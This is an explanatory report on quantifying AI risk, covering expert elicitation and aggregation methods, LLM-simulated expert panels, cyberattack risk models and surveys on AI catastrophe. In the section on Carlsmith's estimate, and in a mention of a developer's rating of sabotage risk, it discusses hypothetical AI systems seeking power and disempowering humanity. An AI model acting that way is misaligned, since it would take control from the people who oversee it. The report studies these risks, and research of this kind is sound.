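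Training usually includes practice questions with known answers, so experts can see how often the correct answer falls outside their ranges. The experts also all need the same background information. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends giving each expert the whole risk model before asking for any numbers.

Barrett and colleagues then asked for four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies in the range. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses this format, and asks for the limits first so that the best guess doesn't anchor them. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, because many people find it hard to give a range that fits a prescribed 90% confidence level.

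The organiser can then convert the ranges to a common level of confidence. For an 80% range, the usual rule is:

new low = best − (best − low) × 80 ÷ confidence

new high = best + (high − best) × 80 ÷ confidence

If an expert expects five AI-assisted attacks costing more than US$100 million, and is 60% confident that the number will be between two and ten, the rule gives an 80% range of one to about twelve. The rule widens the range in proportion to confidence, which is only a rough approximation.

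Experts using IDEA give only a low, a high and a best estimate for the probability of a one-off event, because the true probability can never be observed and compared with their range.

Next, the organiser shows the experts each other's answers and reasons without names, and focuses the discussion on the largest disagreements. One expert may have read the question differently or know of an attack that the others missed. The experts then answer again. Lorenz and Fritz found that in the study by Barrett and colleagues, the spread of the answers fell by about a quarter between the two rounds, though this doesn't necessarily mean the answers became more accurate.

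Structured elicitation takes time and money. Lorenz and Fritz say a three-round study usually takes three to four months. An American study of accidents at five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years.

### How the main methods differ

Soares and colleagues compare the leading methods, which mostly share the same first step but treat discussion and disagreement differently:

| Step | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF | Cooke's classical model |
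|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Individual | Individual | Individual, with a facilitator | Individual, including test questions |
| Contact between experts | Anonymous summaries only | Discussion led by a facilitator | Discussion led by a facilitator, usually face to face | None required |
| Later answers | One or more further individual rounds | One further individual round | One answer agreed by the group | None required |
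| Combination | Convergence or an average | Average, sometimes weighted | Consensus | Average weighted by test results |

The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps answers anonymous so that experts don't defer to a senior colleague. In its classic form, rounds of questions continue until the group reaches consensus, but studies define consensus differently, requiring anywhere from 51% to 80% of the experts to agree. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance and averaging the final answers.

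SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, relies on a skilled facilitator to help the group agree. If the experts still differ, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. Face-to-face discussion can uncover misunderstandings that would go unnoticed in written comments, but it can give a confident speaker too much influence. IDEA keeps the discussion but has experts give their final answers separately, so nobody has to agree in front of the others.

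### Seed questions and Cooke's weights

Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, devised it in the 1980s. In one study that Soares and colleagues describe, experts predicted future rates of antibiotic resistance, and the ten seed questions were about the same kinds of rates in past years.

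For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. With 20 seed questions, that is about 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers.

The calibration score measures how well the results match these shares. If s is the observed share of true answers in an interval and p is the expected share, the mismatch is:

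I = Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

For N questions, the organiser compares 2 × N × I to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large.

Suppose Expert A's results are 2, 8, 8 and 2. Her calibration score is 0.62, so her results are quite consistent with good calibration. Expert B's results are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Half of the true answers fell outside his 90% ranges, and his calibration score is 0.00014.

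The information score rewards narrow ranges. The organiser takes an interval that covers all the experts' answers to a question, with a margin at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated an expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over that interval. Without this score, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

An expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. If A's information score is 1 and B's is 2, their weights before any cut-off are 0.62 and 0.00028. B's narrower ranges double his weight, but A's is still more than 2,000 times as large.

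Small differences in test results can therefore change the weights a lot. If one more true answer had fallen at each end of A's ranges, making her results 3, 7, 7 and 3, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.62 to 0.10. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The organisers also have to find seed questions that test the same knowledge as the real ones.

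### Do the weights improve the answers?

Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of 33 studies. However, this comparison favours performance weights because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results. A proper test would use the quantities each study set out to predict, but their true values rarely become known.

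Several researchers have therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest since the data became public in 2008, according to Cooke (2013) in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*. Robert Clemen, an early critic, left out one question at a time and found no reliable advantage for performance weights. But this test has its own bias, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight in the combined answer to that question.

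Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them. The performance-weighted combinations were about three quarters as statistically accurate as the equally weighted ones, but about twice as informative. When the two scores were multiplied, performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. That result depends on combining the scores this way, and an assessor who is mainly worried about being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights and wider ranges.

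### Combining five answers

Suppose five experts put the probability of an event at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 12.6% and their median is 2%. A third common way to combine estimates is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 1/9 and 50% becomes 1. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives odds of 0.0297, or a probability of about 2.9%.

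Changing a single answer shows how differently the rules treat extremes:

| Rule | Original answers | 0.1% becomes one in a billion | 50% becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.6% | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 0.19% | 4.4% |

The mean is appropriate if one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be right. The highest answers dominate it, and the 50% answer alone contributes 10 of its 12.6 percentage points. Using the median assumes that the middle of the panel is the best guide, so the distance of the extreme answers from the middle doesn't affect the result. This protects against one careless expert, but it also means ignoring an expert who has correctly seen a danger that the others missed.

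The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose experts are as likely to give odds, say, ten times too high as ten times too low. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, which isn't generally true when the experts' probabilities are averaged. But one extremely low answer can greatly reduce the result, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

The choice of rule for combining answers can matter more than adding another expert. A sixth expert who answered 5% would change the mean to 11.4%, the median to 3.5% and the geometric mean of odds to 3.2%. Using the mean of the original five answers instead of their median multiplies the estimate by six.

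The differences can be larger in real data. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* used four rules to combine forecasts of four extinction risks from one tournament. For each risk, the highest combined estimate was between 12 and 179 times the lowest. Between 3% and 6% of the answers were zero, mostly from superforecasters, people selected for their strong forecasting records. The analysis excluded these answers because they would have made the geometric means zero, but this also removed the most sceptical forecasters. An organiser can avoid picking a rule for its result by choosing it before seeing the answers, and can publish the individual answers so that others can try different rules.

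### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi study to compare 24 risks from AI. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

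| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance. The intervals show how much the averages might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong the whole group might be.

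These percentages are means, so a minority of experts can strongly affect them. If four fifths of a panel said 5% and the rest said 85%, the mean would be 21%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the medians may be much lower. The data are public, so other researchers can check the medians.

The chance that at least one of the 18 risks leads to a catastrophe could be much higher than any single estimate. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the combined chance would be 85%. If the same few catastrophes accounted for all 18 risks, it could be little more than 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this combined probability, and they warn that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated.

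A catastrophe could be measured in deaths, money or damage to democracy, so experts who gave the same probability may have had different events in mind. The scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which end at US$10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which begin at US$100 billion. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigation scenario short to avoid anchoring the experts, and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

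Before revising their answers, the experts could see charts of the group's estimates and anonymous comments, with summaries written by a language model. The survey also filled in their earlier answers automatically, which saved time but may have encouraged them to leave those answers unchanged. Saeri and colleagues report the final estimates but not how much they changed between rounds, so readers can't tell from the results how much the feedback mattered. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

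The choice of experts may have raised the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues add that their participants were specialists in AI risk, with no established record as forecasters. The researchers did not use seed questions, so they could not give more weight to the better-calibrated experts.

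### Language models as a simulated panel

Lorenz and Fritz wanted to know whether language models could do the same job faster and more cheaply. They gave one model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each simulated expert gave an estimate and reasons, another copy of the model summarised these without naming the experts, and the experts then revised their answers.

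Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers, similar to seed questions. The panels were given the success rates of various AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, with one result hidden, and had to estimate it in a single round. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the average of the other results would have given errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. Most of the panels' accuracy came from the models' prior knowledge of the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tests, the correlation between estimates and true values became negative for two of the three sets.

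They also compared the panels with two groups of cybersecurity experts who, in an earlier study, had estimated how likely someone was to develop working malware with help from AI models of different abilities. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first group by 5.0 points, and the Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. Agreement with the first group is weak evidence of accuracy, since the second group gave much lower estimates and nobody knows which group was right.

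The panels also gave probabilities close to those of the human experts in the ransomware study by Barrett and colleagues, but differed more on open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers. On a question outside AI, both panels estimated that melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, while the human median was 120 millimetres. The estimates differed even though the human study was published before the models' training ended, so its results could have been in their training data.

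Simulated experts were overconfident too. On the cybersecurity tasks, their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the task set.

Giving a model five roles also produces much less variety than recruiting five people. In the first round of the ransomware study, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts had seen each other's reasons, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. The simulated experts within a panel therefore agree closely mostly because one model wrote all the answers. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between models.

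## Risk models that join measured and judged steps

Experts find it hard to estimate the probability of a large AI-assisted cyberattack directly, and such attacks are too rare to calculate it from past cases. A risk model splits the harm into a chain or network of events and gives each event a probability. Records or experiments can supply some of these probabilities, and experts judge the rest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends splitting the harm until an expert can estimate every step.

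### Trees, networks and simulation

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers join these events with gates. At an AND gate, every event has to happen, so the probabilities multiply. At an OR gate, one event is enough, and if the events are independent the probability is:

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

If a criminal group has two ways into a network and each works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51%.

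An event tree runs forwards from one event, such as a break-in, and branches wherever a defence can hold or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree.

A Bayesian network represents each event or condition as a node, with arrows to the nodes it affects. The modeller gives each node a probability for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. A node for the attackers' skill, for example, can affect the chance of success at several steps.

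Monte Carlo simulation carries the uncertainty about each step through to the result. A computer draws a value for each step from the range experts consider plausible, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the outcomes shows how uncertain the final figure is.

### A chain of four steps

Suppose an analyst wants the probability that criminals use a new AI model to cause US$1 billion of damage this year. She puts the chance that a capable group tries at 0.5, the chance that it gets past the model's safeguards at 0.2, the chance that it then breaks into a major company at 0.3, and the chance that the damage reaches US$1 billion at 0.1. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so she can multiply them:

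0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 0.3%

If each of her numbers could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the result could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 4.8%. The top of that range is 256 times the bottom, although the range for each step spans only a factor of four.

These extremes occur only if all four errors go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, four independent errors of equal size combine into one that is twice as large (√4). The result is then uncertain by a factor of about four either way, from 0.08% to 1.2%. But an analyst who overrates AI's abilities at one step will probably overrate them at the others too, which makes the wider range plausible again.

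### SaferAI's ransomware model

In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a six-step method for building such models and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In one of the nine, criminal groups break into small companies, steal and lock their data, and demand a ransom.

The researchers first estimated the annual loss in a world where AI gives the attackers no real help. They used security firms' surveys, government reports and past cases, and had a cybersecurity expert review the numbers:

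10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × US$0.8 million per success = US$102 million

The 6.4% is itself a product of several steps. A successful attack costs about US$650,000 in recovery and an average of US$165,000 in ransom.

The ransom part of this baseline can be checked against an estimate of worldwide payments. The baseline implies that the ten groups together collect about US$21 million a year in ransoms. SaferAI estimates that they contain about 100 of the 3,000 people in this business, so if everyone else earned as much per person, the total would be roughly US$600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put worldwide ransom payments in 2024 at US$813 million. The two totals are close enough to make the baseline plausible, but comparing them does little to test the recovery costs, which make up most of the loss.

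SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice false probabilities. The researchers falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending a risk model to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but it suggests that expert review can catch some errors.

### From a test score to a probability

To add the effect of AI, SaferAI used two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and chose five, from easy to hard. For each step of the attack, they asked experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if they had an AI that could complete a given task but nothing harder.

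Suppose the experts estimate that a step has a 40% chance of success with an AI that can solve tasks up to the second in difficulty, and a 60% chance with one that can solve tasks up to the fourth. The estimate for a new model that can solve tasks up to the third would then be about 50%, and nobody would have to consult the experts again. This saves a lot of time, since each expert needs up to a month of part-time work to estimate one scenario.

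The benchmark score is measured, but the link from the score to the probability is a judgement, because nobody has observed how much more often criminals succeed when their AI can solve a particular competition puzzle. Some of the links are weak. For example, SaferAI had no benchmark for negotiating a ransom, so it used Cybench, on the grounds that performance on its cryptography tasks gives some indication of how well an attacker could lock the data.

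### The simulated result

Nine human experts estimated this scenario, but the detailed figures that SaferAI published come from language models playing five experts. The simulation drew 100,000 samples for each level of AI:

| Quantity | Baseline, best estimate | With the best AI of October 2025: most likely value (5th to 95th percentile) | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
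| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Annual loss | US$102 million | US$103 million (US$8.8 million to US$1.75 billion) | US$196 million (US$30 million to US$2.9 billion) |

The baseline column multiplies best estimates together, while the other columns give the peak of a simulated distribution. Comparing them directly gives the false impression that the AI of October 2025 made no difference to the annual loss and reduced the chance of success.

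With the AI of October 2025, multiplying the most likely values of the nine uncertain steps gives about an 11% chance of success, but the most likely value in the simulation is 1.6%. The simulated value is lower because the ranges for some steps extend a long way down, and one low draw is enough to make the whole product small. The simulated losses are skewed too, with many modest values and a few enormous ones, so their average is well above their most likely value. SaferAI therefore compares averages when it measures the effect of AI, and by that measure current AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios.

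In the other two, AI appeared to reduce the loss. SaferAI attributes this partly to the simulated experts' view that current tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their giving narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the high values lowers the average even if the experts' best guess stays the same, so the second cause is a flaw in the estimates, not an effect of AI.

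The human experts expected AI to increase ransomware losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as much. The choice of experts therefore adds uncertainty that the published range of US$8.8 million to US$1.75 billion leaves out. The range describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, and losses in a single year could be much higher. SaferAI warns that its method probably understates the total if rare, very costly attacks account for much of it. The model also leaves out improvements in defence, which would reduce losses. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

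### Measuring one step

Researchers can sometimes replace a judged step with an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted real laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the work needed to make a virus.

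In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. With so few successes, the data are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. A trial with 80% power to detect a doubling would have needed about 320 people in each group.

Individual tasks gave more information because more people completed them. Hong and colleagues pooled the task results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

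A risk model multiplies the probabilities of its steps, so this interval carries over to the result. Suppose a four-step chain for a biological attack has a probability of 0.3% without AI, and one of its steps is a laboratory task that succeeds 20% of the time. Multiplying that success rate by 1.4 raises the chain's probability to 0.42%, and the ends of the interval give 0.22% and 0.79%. If the chain has three such tasks with low success rates, and AI affects them all equally, the multiplier for the chain is 1.4³, or about 2.7, with an interval of 0.4 to 18.

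Measurements of AI's effects also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. In cybersecurity, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that neither novices nor fairly technical users could complete some complex tasks with 2025 chatbots, but that anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can now do them with newer public models. A risk model that used the 2025 results would understate what novices can do now. RAND adds that such tests leave out how AI helps defenders.

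### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* says that published attempts to quantify risk tend to neglect this.

Suppose an alarm and a backup system each fail in 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% of attacks. But suppose one attack in five comes from a skilled group that defeats each defence 42% of the time, while other attackers defeat each one 2% of the time. Each defence still fails in 10% of attacks overall, but both fail together in about 3.6%. A Bayesian network with a node for the attackers' skill would give this figure, while a chain that multiplied the two averages would underestimate it by a factor of more than three.

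Dependence between steps can also reduce a risk. If a first serious incident leads companies to strengthen their defences, the later steps towards a catastrophe become less likely.

SaferAI asks experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. In each round of the simulation, it also takes all the values from one expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about one step stays pessimistic about the rest. But it doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attacking groups, although easier attacks would probably attract more of them. As a result, a high chance of success coincides with a large number of groups too rarely, and the simulation produces the worst outcomes less often than it should.

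### Missing routes and long chains

A chain gives the probability of one route to a harm. If ten independent routes each have a probability of 0.3%, the chance that at least one leads to the harm is about 3%. SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, from which it selected nine scenarios. Within those scenarios, it assigned no probability to routes it had not thought of. Its estimates therefore cover only part of the total risk, and SaferAI says wholly new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

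Critics also argue that long chains make risks look too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. Trump won, though one such surprise does not refute a 2% forecast. The problem is that a candidate who has survived five stages has shown that he is stronger than expected, so his chance at the sixth should have been well above 50%.

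Reluctance to give very high probabilities has a similar effect. An expert who is almost certain of each of ten conditions, but gives each only 90%, ends up with 35% for all ten together.

A long chain does not have to give a low probability. Splitting a 20% step into a 40% step and a 50% step leaves the product unchanged, provided the 50% assumes that the first step has happened. Chains can also exaggerate a risk, since a detailed story may make every step seem more plausible than it is. With finer steps, experts may also imagine different mechanisms, so that their combined estimate describes no coherent scenario.

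One check is to ask experts for the probability of the whole outcome as well and compare it with the product of the step probabilities. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked about the whole outcome directly. Respondents estimated the chance that at least one attack by a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, would cause US$10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that the AI capability in question was widely available. Asking directly avoids multiplying the probabilities of many small steps but gives less insight into why the experts expect the increase, and GovAI warns that the sample was small.

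### Carlsmith's estimate for loss of control

For loss of control over AI, there is no baseline from past cases, so most or all of the steps depend on judgement. The best-known example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which estimates the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 in six steps:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
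| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that stay within their designers' intentions are much harder to build than ones that don't but are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over US$1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 40% |
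| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the result varied from about 0.1% to 40%.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new values for the six steps. Small changes to the steps are enough to double the result. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives slightly more than 10%, and few people could justify choosing 46% over 40% for a question of this kind. The individual steps show where people disagree better than the product does. For example, someone who now considers the first step certain but accepts the other five numbers would put the risk at about 8%.

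### When the model itself is wrong

Ranges for the individual steps do not cover the possibility that the model has the wrong structure or contains a mistake. The formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use to account for flawed calculations also applies to risk models. If a model gives a probability of 10⁻⁹, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the corrected probability is about 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from the case in which the model is flawed. An independent check that halved the chance of a flaw would therefore roughly halve the corrected probability, while refining the calculation until it gave 10⁻¹² would hardly change it.

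Ord and colleagues use the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test as an example of such a flaw. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Varying the numbers in their calculation would not have revealed the missing reaction.

The correction is smaller when the calculated probability is already high. If someone accepts Carlsmith's 5% but thinks there is a 20% chance that his six steps describe the problem wrongly, and would put the risk at 20% in that case, her overall estimate is about 8%. If she would put it at 1% instead, her overall estimate is about 4%. Both the chance of a flaw and the risk in that case are further judgements, so the correction accounts for a possible flaw in the model but doesn't make the estimate more precise.

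### What the EU asks for and what developers report

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires developers of the most advanced models to build scenarios for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to such models, and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Their methods for this risk modelling and estimation must be at least "state of the art", but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on what it should mean.

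The Code allows a developer to report risk as a probability distribution, a matrix or a verbal score such as "moderate". In their 2026 risk reports, developers have mostly used words such as "low" and "very low". Anthropic, for instance, called the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low".

A verbal rating avoids false precision, but one reader may take "very low" to mean 1% and another one in a million. A developer's own estimate could also rise tenfold between two reports while the wording stays the same. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a compromise proposed by Anna Wisakanto and colleagues. Assessors choose from a scale of likelihood levels, each with a stated range of odds. The ranges are wide, but a reader can see when an estimate has moved from one to another.

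Numerical estimates also let people test a risk model against what happens. SaferAI gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cyberattacks. If recorded losses don't change, the model's estimates and structure need review. This test works for common cybercrime, which causes losses every year, but for loss of control over AI there are no yearly losses to compare with a model's predictions.

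Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to identify what the field still lacks, and published the results in September 2026. Their open questions about validation include how to establish that a risk model is good enough to use, which quality measures to apply, and how to keep track of the model's assumptions as AI systems change. They also call for independent evaluation of risk models and for institutions that can keep the models up to date, but leave open who should build a model and who should check it.

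## Surveys and forecasting panels on AI catastrophe

Carlsmith split the catastrophe into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. Most published estimates come from simply asking people for the probability of the whole outcome. For outcomes by 2100, these studies' medians range from 0.12% to 20%. The studies asked different kinds of people about different events, so their results need sorting by respondent and event before comparison.

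### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In September 2026 it published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on answers from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

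The general question, which set no deadline, asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The quoted wording includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In the 2024 survey, the median doubled to 10% while the mean rose by only two points, probably because people like round numbers. If many respondents answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%, a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean is so much higher than the median because 26% of respondents gave at least 25%.

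Those two percentages pool answers from 1,489 people to three versions of the question. One version is general, one covers only the next 100 years, and one is about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Everyone also answered a separate question about how good or bad AI's long-run effects will be, with human extinction given as an example of the worst category. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 the median was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other.

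The question about losing control had the higher median, 10%, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, and a small shift in how many chose each round number could explain the gap. Naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

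### What a 10% response rate leaves open

Nine in ten invited researchers did not answer in 2024. Without information about them, the share of all invited researchers who would have given a probability of 10% or more could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

Neither end of the range is likely, but moderate differences in willingness to reply also affect the result. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others. They made up 51% of respondents, but they would then be only 34% of everyone invited, and the median for the whole group would be below 10%. If they were half as likely to reply, they would be 68% of everyone invited.

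Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts had looked for such a bias, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on that survey, says that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Comparing groups, such as students and professors, can't show whether the more worried members of each group were more likely to respond, because nobody knows what the non-respondents think. AI Impacts also points out that its four questions got similar answers, but the same pool of volunteers answered all four, so the similarity doesn't rule out this bias.

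Sampling bias could also make the survey's estimates too low. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Several of the highest personal estimates in 2026 came from current or former employees of those companies.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 forecasters, including superforecasters and specialists in the risks concerned, and rewarded them for explaining their forecasts and persuading each other. They estimated the probability of a catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within a five-year period, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

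The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for extinction through nuclear war or disease, but the gap was widest for AI.

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, and *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes the convergence as minimal. This casts some doubt on the hope that discussion will bring out the right answer, because participants had months to argue and a reason to listen.

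About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Studying the risk may have led experts to the movement, or the reverse. The experts' median estimate would probably have been lower if the Institute had chosen AI experts at random.

### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

Critics of the tournament suggested that the two sides hadn't talked for long enough, or that the experts who could best explain the danger had stayed away. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller group of 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

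The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were researchers whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. Because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the two medians show what committed members of each camp believe, but not how many experts belong to each camp.

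The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below US$1 trillion, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held regular video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Individual forecasts still ranged from one in a million to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned.

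The debate caused little of even that small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because, they said, governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover. The study's definition of existential catastrophe excludes takeovers that leave many people alive, so this participant may have been just as worried as before.

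The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a strong one. A concerned forecaster starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event happens by 2030. If it happens, she will move to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, to 29.7%. The two possibilities have to average out to her present forecast:

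0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

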